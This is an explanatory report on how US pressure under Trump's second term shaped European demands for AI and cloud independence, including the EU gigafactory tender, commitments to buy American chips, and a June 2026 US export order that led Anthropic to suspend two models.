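# How Trump's second term changed European demands for AI independence from the United States

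## Europe's dependence on American AI and the US pressure that began in 2025

European governments, companies and researchers get most of their advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from the United States. Politicians in Brussels and several national capitals have wanted to change that for years, and since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 they have pressed harder, backing their demands with more money and more draft laws. Other Europeans think that reducing this dependence would cost too much or would damage the alliance that Europe relies on for its defence. The two sides argue about who makes the chips, runs the data centres and trains the models, and about who could switch them off and who writes the rules for them.

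Three terms recur. *Strategic autonomy* is the ability to act on one's own decisions without needing another power's permission or supplies. *Technological sovereignty* is control over the technology a society relies on. Some people who use the phrase want Europeans to own the technology, while others only want European customers to be free to switch supplier. An *Atlanticist* believes that Europe's security and prosperity depend on close alliance with the United States. That belief is compatible with wanting the freedom to switch supplier, so the camps overlap more than their speeches suggest.

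European demands for AI independence predate Trump's second term. *Technical is political* (2025), a brief from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, reports that member states were already split in July 2022 over a planned EU security certificate for cloud services, including whether it should require protection from non-European law.

### Chips, cloud and models

AI services depend on several layers of suppliers, starting with those that make the specialised chips used to train and run models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. Europe therefore controls one essential step in chip production, but this does not guarantee European data centres a supply of finished AI chips.

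The next layer above chips is the cloud, which consists of data centres whose owners rent out computing over the internet. Most European firms that need compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) rent it this way. The top layer is the models. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the leading frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer, but its models are less capable than theirs.

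Europe's dependence is easiest to measure in cloud computing. *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), published in July by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 70% of the European market. All European providers together had 15%, down from 29% in 2017. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. EUISS gives a similar combined share for the three American firms, 65% in 2024.

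These are shares of revenue from rented infrastructure, in a Europe that includes the United Kingdom. They do not measure how hard it would be for a given hospital or ministry to move its data elsewhere, and they leave out most of what people mean by AI. The European share fell to 15% by 2022 and has stayed about there since. European providers more than tripled their revenues between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, estimated that US cloud companies were investing about €10 billion a quarter in Europe, which he called "an impossible hill to climb" for challengers. Europe's dependence was therefore in place well before Trump returned to office in January 2025. After he did, many Europeans began to judge the United States differently as a supplier.

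### Vance in Paris

Within days of taking office, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that EU fines on American technology companies were "a form of taxation", according to Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025). Vice President JD Vance set out the new American position more fully on 11 February 2025, three weeks into the term, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France and co-hosted by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit in the series. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), an online transcript with tidied grammar, then records four points: American AI would remain the world's standard and America the partner of choice; excessive regulation could kill the industry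 at birth; AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and the administration would pursue AI in a way that created jobs for American workers.

VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quoted him as saying that the United States "possesses all components of the full AI stack", from chip design to applications. He added that the administration would ensure that the most powerful systems were built in the United States, with chips designed and made there. He told the other governments that America wanted to work with all of them and that they were welcome to copy its approach. In return, he wanted them to change how they regulated AI. Tri States Public Radio (2025) reported that he asked his "European friends, in particular," to face AI "with optimism rather than trepidation".

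He objected to how the Digital Services Act, the EU law that obliges online platforms to police content, treats what he called so-called misinformation. He said that under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, smaller firms faced endless compliance costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some blocked EU users as a result. He also said that foreign governments were reportedly considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and Bloomberg quoted him as saying that America "cannot and will not accept that".

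Near the end, he warned about China without naming it. He argued that countries that bought cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian states were tying themselves to a master who would dig into their information infrastructure and seize it. This argument depends on who controls the supplier and what that government might do, so it can apply to any country's suppliers, and over the next year many Europeans applied it to American cloud companies. Atlanticists would answer that the character of the government is decisive, because the United States is a democracy with courts and a treaty obligation to defend most of Europe, while China is neither a democracy nor an ally.

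People interpreted the speech differently. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed it as a rejection of risk-averse European regulation. Europeans who already thought the EU over-regulated could agree with much of it and take the offer of partnership at face value, since the country with the best AI was looking for customers. To Europeans who cared about the Digital Services Act, Vance had attached a condition to the sale that concerned laws passed by elected European legislators.

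Europe's grievance over AI chips began under Joe Biden, a Democrat and Atlanticist. Bloomberg noted that his administration had restricted exports of AI chips to some EU member states and that EU officials were asking the Trump administration to reverse this, which it did in May 2025. At the time of the Paris summit, Biden's restrictions were the only formal American limit on selling AI hardware to EU countries.

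More than 60 countries, including China, France, India and Canada, signed the summit's declaration calling for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). "This is not about the U.S.," the prime minister's spokesman said. Whatever Britain's motives, countries did not divide simply by which side of the Atlantic they were on.

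European leaders answered Vance mildly, and neither Macron nor Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed that Europe stop buying American AI. Macron defended regulation on commercial grounds, saying that people would not use AI they did not trust: "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress." He presented Europe as a third way that would avoid relying too much on either the United States or China. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen rejected the claim that Europe was late to the AI race, saying that the race was far from over. She said AI had to be safe and trusted, but she conceded to Vance that the EU had to cut red tape and promised that it would. The same day she launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI that the Commission had almost certainly planned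 before Vance spoke.

### Tariffs, chips and visas

Ten days later, on 21 February 2025, Trump turned the complaint into policy with a memorandum in which he told his trade and finance officials how to treat foreign rules and taxes that hit American technology firms (Federal Register, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines*, 2025). The administration would respond with tariffs and whatever other steps it found necessary if a foreign government imposed a fine, tax or other burden that was "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property" away from American companies (White House, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines*, 2025).

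The memorandum ordered reviews but imposed no tariffs itself. The US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy, was to decide whether to reopen investigations into the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Trump's first administration had opened those investigations in 2019 and 2020. Under a newer provision, officials were to examine whether any EU or British practice led American companies to moderate content in ways that undermined free expression. American businesses were also to get a way to report foreign rules that hurt them. The text does not mention AI or threaten to withhold American technology. Its stated purpose was to let American firms keep selling abroad and retain more of the proceeds.

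Tariffs then dominated the spring and summer. In April Trump set a 20% duty on EU goods and within days cut it to 10% for a negotiating period. He threatened 50% in May and 30% in July, before the two sides settled on 15% at the end of that month. The dispute was mostly about trade deficits, and digital law was one grievance among several. Under the terms recorded in the joint statement of 21 August, the EU accepted the 15% rate without an equivalent tariff of its own and, according to Bômont's *Reining in the US ‘tech-industrial complex’*, agreed to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

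Four days later Trump posted a new threat on his social network to impose substantial additional tariffs on countries that did not remove their digital taxes, legislation or regulations. He also threatened to "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. He named no country, but the Associated Press (2025) reported that people took the post as aimed at the EU's digital rules. The Commission's spokeswoman, Paula Pinho, answered that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their own territory, according to Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025).

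The threat to restrict chip exports bears more directly on AI than any other US threat of 2025. Tariffs make it more expensive for Europeans to sell to Americans, while a restriction on chip exports would stop Europeans from buying chips they cannot make themselves. The president had now publicly proposed such a restriction as a punishment for passing laws. *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the August threats had heightened fears around the world about whether countries could still govern the technology used on their own soil, though it added that these fears were as old as the platform economy.

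In early December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what he called harassment of American ones, and he named Mistral among the possible targets. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. The best known was Thierry Breton, a French former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four were campaigners against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, who run organisations founded in Britain, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. Macron called the bans intimidation aimed at undermining Europe's digital sovereignty. The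 bans did not cut off anyone's access to chips or AI models, but they showed that Washington would penalise individuals for their part in making or defending a European law.

### Greenland

The sharpest crisis began over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark that Trump had long wanted, rather than over technology. In January 2026, several European countries sent small military contingents there to support the Danes. On 17 January, Trump announced tariffs on goods from eight countries: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June, and stay until the United States had a deal to buy the island. All eight countries are in NATO, and six are in the EU.

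Macron wanted the EU to be ready to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows it to restrict trade in goods and services with a country that tries to coerce it. Because the law covers services, the EU could have used it to retaliate against American technology companies, but it did not. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced the framework of a future agreement on Greenland and the Arctic, and dropped the tariffs before any had taken effect.

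The European Parliament had by then suspended its work on legislation to carry out the EU's side of the 2025 trade deal by removing duties on American industrial goods. It resumed that work in February. On 22 January it also passed a resolution calling for European technological sovereignty, but members had been preparing the text since 2025, so the Greenland dispute did not prompt it. In Davos on 20 January, von der Leyen had called for a new form of European independence that went well beyond technology. The dispute probably gave such calls a larger and more worried audience, but most of the texts and programmes were already under way.

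### The inference about technology

Many Europeans concluded from these events that Europe should not leave the United States able to use technology against it. They reasoned that the United States had shown it would hurt allies economically to get what it wanted, including changes to their laws and, in Denmark's case, territory. In their view, it could also use technology to hurt them, and Europeans have fewer alternatives to American cloud services and AI chips than American importers have to European cars or wine. Bômont, an analyst at the EU's security think tank, holds a version of this view. She argues that Trump has already exploited Europe's structural dependencies in his trade war, and that the EU should keep cooperating with Washington only if it builds up its own capacity and obtains guarantees that its digital dependence won't be used as a weapon. She also says that Brussels was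 already discussing digital sovereignty before Trump's return moved it to the top of the agenda.

The US government's willingness to impose tariffs is poor evidence that it would order American companies to stop serving Europe. Tariffs are meant to protect domestic producers, while such an order would take away their customers. The February memorandum sought to defend the European revenues of American technology firms, which a general cut-off would destroy. Europe is one of these firms' largest markets, so they have strong reason to lobby against a cut-off.

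In his August post, Trump did threaten to withhold chips. But he made the threat four days after the EU had promised to buy $40 billion of the same chips, and by the end of the Greenland crisis he had not carried it out against the EU. This may mean that commercial interest restrains him, or that he was still holding the threat in reserve.

Advocates of independence reply that their case does not depend on Trump's intentions. A firm facing a tariff loses some sales and adjusts, but a tax office that loses its cloud provider stops working that day and would need years to build a replacement. Because a cut-off would do so much more damage, even a small chance of one might justify spending on European alternatives. This seems right, but it does not settle how much to spend. Atlanticists can fairly point out that the alternatives are expensive and may be worse, and that a visible effort to push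 out American suppliers could provoke the quarrel it is meant to guard against. Both sides were arguing mainly from threats until June 2026, when a US order cut off two models made by Anthropic.

### What the polls measured

Public trust in the United States fell over the same period. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, has repeatedly asked Europeans whether they see the United States as an ally that shares their country's interests and values, a necessary partner with which their country must cooperate, a rival, or an adversary. *Transatlantic twilight* (Puglierin, Varvelli and Zerka, 2025) analyses the survey taken before Trump took office. ECFR's *How Trump is making China great again* and *The European archipelago* cover the survey taken a year later, and *Home alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) covers the most recent one.

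| Fieldwork | European sample | See the US as an ally |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 18,507 people in 14 countries | 22% |
| November 2025 | 16,393 people | 16% |
| May 2026 | 19,481 people in 15 countries | 11% |

The share halved in eighteen months, but the waves covered different countries. Romania and Ukraine were in the first wave but not in the last, which added Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden. The first wave came just after Trump had won the election, and Puglierin and colleagues thought his victory had probably already lowered the share, though they said their data could not confirm the cause. The second wave preceded the Greenland crisis, so the last five points of the fall span that crisis, the American war with Iran and the energy shock that came with the war, and nobody can separate their effects.

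Europeans who no longer saw the United States as an ally did not necessarily want to break with it. In May 2026, half of the respondents called the United States a necessary partner, and 25% called it a rival or an adversary. Most expected relations to improve after Trump left office. Only 29% supported replacing NATO with a purely European organisation, and about as many opposed it. Kobzová and Zerka asked about defence and energy but reported nothing on AI or cloud services, so their results do not measure how much voters would pay for a European data centre.

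Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europeans call for greater independence* (2026), from a German foundation that polls in all 27 member states, found that 73% of EU citizens wanted the Union to go its own way after decades of close alignment with the United States. In 2024, when Biden was still president, 63% already did.

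## The gigafactory programme and its American chips

The EU's largest project for AI independence is a plan to support up to seven very large data centres, called AI gigafactories. European-controlled groups would run them in Europe, and most of their chips would come from American companies. The plan extends a programme that the European Commission presented in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office.

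### From AI factories to gigafactories

The earlier programme created AI factories, EU-backed supercomputing centres that give researchers and firms access to AI compute. The Commission announced the first seven in December 2024, and there are now 19. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, oversees them. The most powerful uses JUPITER, a German machine equivalent to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. EU governments considered even the most advanced AI factories suited mainly to mid-range models, according to the Council of the EU's draft *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025).

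When von der Leyen launched InvestAI in Paris on 11 February 2025, she said that companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and that the EU would add €50 billion, for a total of €200 billion. This included a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, roughly four times as many as the AI factories then under construction. Von der Leyen compared the project to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) explained that the first public money was to come from existing EU programmes. Little of the €200 billion was therefore new spending from the EU budget.

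On 9 April 2025, the Commission made the gigafactories part of a broader strategy, the AI Continent Action Plan, and said it now wanted up to five of them. The plan also included shared data collections for training models, a strategy to get industry and public bodies to use AI, training for AI specialists, and a help desk for firms trying to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission also promised a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

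The Commission's call for expressions of interest in gigafactories had drawn 76 proposals from 16 countries by the time it closed on 20 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The proposals did not commit anyone to spending money, and EuroHPC did not yet have the legal power to support a gigafactory. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation to give it that power, and the Council adopted the regulation on 16 January 2026. During the negotiations, governments agreed that one gigafactory could spread over several sites or countries as long as one site reached full size. They also tightened the safeguards on companies from outside the participating countries.

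EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026, more than a year after the expressions of interest closed. The maximum number of sites had risen again, to seven. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) attributed the increase to strong interest from governments and industry.

### What the EU has promised to pay

EuroHPC does not offer the winners construction grants. Each winning consortium must raise the money and open its site within 18 months of signing a contract. Only then do the EU and the participating states begin to pay, in instalments over five years, for a share of the computing time. They act as a guaranteed customer, which should make it easier for the consortium to borrow. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the projects into two lots and two phases:

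| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The chip figures are in H100 equivalents. Nvidia brought out the H100 in 2022 and has since released much faster chips, each of which counts as more than one H100. A Lot 2 winner could therefore meet the final minimum with far fewer than 100,000 physical chips, whereas von der Leyen had promised about 100,000 latest-generation chips at every site.

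The EU can contribute at most €5 billion over both phases, with €500 million for each of four projects and €1 billion for each of three. Participating states must at least match that amount, which brings public funding to about €10 billion. The Commission hopes that private investors will add at least €20 billion. The resulting €30 billion is 15% of the €200 billion that von der Leyen announced in Paris, and most of the rest is pledges that the EU cannot enforce.

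The €30 billion is a projection. EuroHPC limits the EU's payments to 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, so the EU would pay out its full €5 billion only if the winners together spent more than €29 billion on equipment. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. A consortium that spent €5 billion entirely on equipment would qualify for at most €850 million. A Lot 2 winner would have to spend almost €6 billion on equipment to collect the full €1 billion.

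*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU had committed only about €1 billion. The tender documents confirm this. The contracts legally bind the EU only to Phase 1, which comes to €400 million for Lot 1 and €600 million for Lot 2. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments and the European Parliament still have to agree. With the matching national money, firm public funding comes to about €2 billion, or 1% of the €200 billion headline figure, and it will be less if fewer than seven projects succeed.

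The EU cannot commit money from a budget that does not yet exist, so the small guaranteed sum is no sign of bad faith. But that sum buys much less than the word "gigafactory" suggests. In phase 1, a Lot 1 site needs only about as many chips as JUPITER already has, and it triples in size only in the phase without guaranteed funding. At the rate Synergy Research Group estimated for mid-2025, American cloud companies would invest as much in Europe in nine months as the gigafactory programme's entire hoped-for budget.

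### Deadlines and bidders

EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for all bids. In October it extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies seldom submit such large bids early. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027. It said in *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. Lot 2 closed on 3 December, and two days later EuroHPC had not announced how many bids it had received.

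Several groups had made their plans public by then. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists the members of the Spanish group as the state's technology investment company, the Catalan government, Telefónica, the construction group ACS, Santander and the AI firm Multiverse Computing. In mid-November Catalonia approved the sale of land at Móra la Nova for the project, which had to meet the 3 December deadline, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reported that Portugal planned a bid for the port of Sines with up to €200 million of public money. This is the same amount as the EU's phase 1 payment for a Lot 2 project.

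Nokia, Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy-storage firm Skeleton announced a joint bid on 16 November. They want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). French companies are also bidding as AION. Agence Europe lists Finland and France among the countries in Lot 1, which suggests that both groups may have until February to submit their bids.

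Governments with very different views of Washington can evidently support the gigafactories. Eighteen of the 27 member states have agreed to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. They include France, whose leaders have long argued for strategic autonomy, as well as Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American military protection.

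EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to see the first sites running by mid-2028. The Lot 1 extension makes that date doubtful for the medium-sized sites.

### The promise to buy American chips

In the summer of 2025, while governments were still negotiating the gigafactory regulation, the Commission was trying to end the tariff dispute with Trump. Its efforts led to the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (European Commission, 2025) of 21 August, which lists 19 points, mostly on goods, energy and investment.

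Under the statement, the United States charges a 15% tariff on most EU goods, which includes the ordinary customs duty. Where the ordinary duty is above 15%, it charges that duty instead. Washington also promised to cap its separate national-security tariffs on European pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and lumber at 15%, and to lower car tariffs to the same level once the EU introduced legislation to cut its own duties. In return, the EU said it intended to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods and to buy $750 billion of American energy by the end of 2028. It also said European companies were expected to invest another $600 billion in the United States.

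In the same paragraph as the oil and gas, the EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion worth of AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to adopt "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States", so that the technology does not leak to "destinations of concern", which in practice mainly means China. Once those requirements are in place, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate such exports". In a later point, both sides agree to cooperate on export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

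On digital policy, both sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms operators for the traffic they generate. Both sides agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not mention the Digital Services Act or define "unjustified".

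The promise to buy $40 billion of American AI chips has no deadline, no named buyer and no penalty for missing it. The Commission buys few AI chips itself and cannot order companies to buy them. Even if the gigafactory consortia spent their entire €30 billion on American chips, that would be only about $34.5 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate. Data centres outside the programme would probably have to spend most of the $40 billion, and some of them would have bought American chips anyway.

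When the tender opened in July 2026, the Commission followed up with letters of intent from AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*, it presented the letters as a continuation of the trade deal and said they would give gigafactory consortia "seamless access" to hardware. BTW Media pointed out that the letters are neither orders nor delivery guarantees. They also could not protect customers if Washington banned the export of a chip to Europe, because Nvidia would have to comply with the ban despite its letter.

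### Owning the building and buying the chips

Critics object that the EU's spending on AI independence could make it more dependent on foreign companies. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, warned in March that this would happen if large non-European cloud companies dominated the consortia or received the publicly funded computing capacity. Its letter was about cloud providers, but a similar objection applies to chips, because much of the money will go to Nvidia or its American competitors no matter who runs the data centre.

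EuroHPC has largely settled who will run the sites. Each consortium's coordinator must be an EU company controlled by EU owners, and EuroHPC assesses control by looking at vetoes, board seats, and commercial and financial ties as well as share ownership. American companies can therefore join a consortium but not lead it. The company that hosts the site must be established in an EU country. Qualified staff must carry out the critical operations inside the EU, and operational data must stay there, out of reach of foreign courts and security services. A public oversight body must approve any substantial change of ownership.

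Amazon, Microsoft or Google could rent capacity in a gigafactory as a major early customer and sell services from it outside most of the sovereignty rules, which is a large exception, though EuroHPC would still screen users. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that consortia may need such customers to make sites this large profitable, because European demand may be too small at first. EuroHPC requires bidders to plan for a broader European customer base over time. If that demand does not come, a European-controlled company could end up mainly renting capacity to the American companies whose market share the EU wants to reduce.

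A gigafactory is expected to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening, but the requirements for hardware are much weaker. EuroHPC only encourages bidders to consider European chip designs by phase 2, if they judge them mature and competitive enough. It also designed the scoring to reward the latest and most powerful technology, which for now favours American chips.

The case for buying American chips is that no European company sells one that can compete with Nvidia's for training frontier models. A gigafactory with inferior chips would attract few customers and produce weaker models, which would leave Europeans more dependent on American ones. The European Commission adds that steady demand from the gigafactories will encourage European companies to design AI chips and later to manufacture them. That could happen only if the consortia eventually buy European chips,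 and the scoring gives them little reason to do so until those chips are competitive.

Atlanticists can also defend the August statement as the best available protection for Europe's chip supply. Under it, Europe adopts American security rules and the United States helps chips reach Europe, which could prevent a repeat of Biden's chip restrictions. American chipmakers want European customers, and their own suppliers depend on ASML's machines, so a rupture would hurt both sides. But the United States promised only to "endeavour" to help, and the president threatened to restrict chip exports four days after the statement.

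European control of a data centre reduces the risk of a sudden shutdown, but it does not secure the supply of new chips. An American cloud company can suspend a customer's account in minutes if its government orders it to. Chips that a European operator has already installed would be much harder to disable, so a European gigafactory could probably keep working for years after an export ban, but it could not easily expand and its equipment would fall behind. Seven winners would need at least the equivalent of 220,000 H100s for phase 1 and 600,000 by the end of phase 2. They could therefore open with little more than a third of the final total, and Washington would have leverage over the supply of the rest.

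AI chips become outdated quickly, which makes this worse. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* cites the concern that the chips will have lost value, in both performance and price, by the time the sites open. An operator that must keep buying new chips to stay competitive needs a supplier that is free to keep selling them. The gigafactories would therefore give Europe valuable time to react to a cut-off, but not technological sovereignty in the sense of owning the technology. A choice between Nvidia and AMD would somewhat help those who only want to be free to switch supplier, but the US government can restrict both.

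### How much of this Trump caused

The plan for gigafactories predates Vance's speech and the tariffs, so neither was its origin. The AI factories date from January 2024. In September of that year Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended in a report for the Commission that the EU expand its computing capacity for AI. In a strategy paper of 29 January 2025, thirteen days before Vance spoke, the Commission announced that it would propose AI gigafactories. Trump had been in office for nine days, and the Commission normally takes months to prepare such a paper.

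American competition is a better explanation for the scale. On 21 January 2025, at the White House, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years. Three weeks later, von der Leyen presented her own figure of €200 billion. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that she was responding to Stargate, and most of her total came from pledges that companies had made separately. Trump hosted the Stargate announcement, but Europeans learned from it that they were falling behind, which they could also have concluded under a friendlier president.

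The Chinese company DeepSeek gave them a similar reason on 20 January 2025, when it released a model that came close to the best American ones at what seemed a much lower cost. When von der Leyen launched InvestAI, the Commission's announcement quoted her on health care, research and competitiveness, and she did not present the gigafactories as protection against the United States.

Her emphasis changed as the conflict with Washington grew. By September 2025 she was calling European AI "essential for our future independence". Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) linked the tender to fast-growing concern about digital dependency. The detailed rules against foreign control and foreign legal orders fit this shift, and Trump's conduct probably made governments more willing to accept them. But member states had been arguing since 2022 about protecting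 cloud services from non-European law, so some version of these rules was likely anyway. The EU's firm funding is also evidence against a strong Trump effect, since €1 billion from a budget agreed years earlier is a modest response to an emergency.

Trump's influence is easiest to trace in the chip purchases. The EU promised to buy $40 billion of American chips in a deal to limit his tariffs, and the Commission described the letters of intent as a follow-up to that deal. US pressure therefore tied Europe's independence programme more closely to American suppliers, although the consortia would probably have chosen Nvidia anyway.

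## The US order of June 2026 that cut off two Anthropic models

Long before June 2026, Europeans worried that Washington could order a US company to stop serving customers abroad, and that the company would have to obey. They called this an American "kill switch" and usually illustrated it with the story of one man's email account.

### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court's judges had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" now risked fines and prison. In May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss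 provider. Quell's sources were court staff, and Microsoft did not respond to her request for comment.

Microsoft (2025) gave its own account on 28 May, saying it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended its services to the ICC. Both accounts can be true, because the court kept its Microsoft services while Khan lost his. The dispute was over who had disconnected him. In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs that the court had made the decision, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct that evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The correction supports the court staff's account.

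The sanctions named Khan, not the court, which kept working. In October 2025, the ICC confirmed it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source product from a German state-owned company. Months later, it was still using Microsoft for other things, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had promised in Brussels that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, Fortune reported. At the hearing in February 2026, Milward argued that Americans had little reason to cut off an ally that buys one of their greatest exports. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, then asked what would stop the White House from moving on from tariffs to suspending cloud services. Four months later, the Commerce Department cut off all US allies from two Anthropic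 models, for reasons unrelated to trade.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software against hackers.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told it to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for supplying them without one. US officials feared that someone had found a way around a model's safeguards.

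Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government had cited national security without giving specifics, and that the company disagreed with the decision but was complying. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that evening. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

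The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

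### Why Americans lost access too

American export controls apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad. *What is a deemed export?*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer in Boston who shows a controlled design to a French colleague has exported it to France. Permanent residents are exempt. Lutnick's letter included deemed exports, so it also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees.

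A laboratory or a chip company can follow this rule because it can check its employees' papers, but Anthropic was selling a cloud service to a very large number of people. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, since a French engineer in Boston connects from an American address. Anthropic therefore had to cut off all users that evening to be sure of excluding every foreigner.

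Lutnick's power to do this is doubtful. Customers use Fable 5 remotely, so the model stays in the data centre and only their questions and its answers travel. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau did not already have that power.

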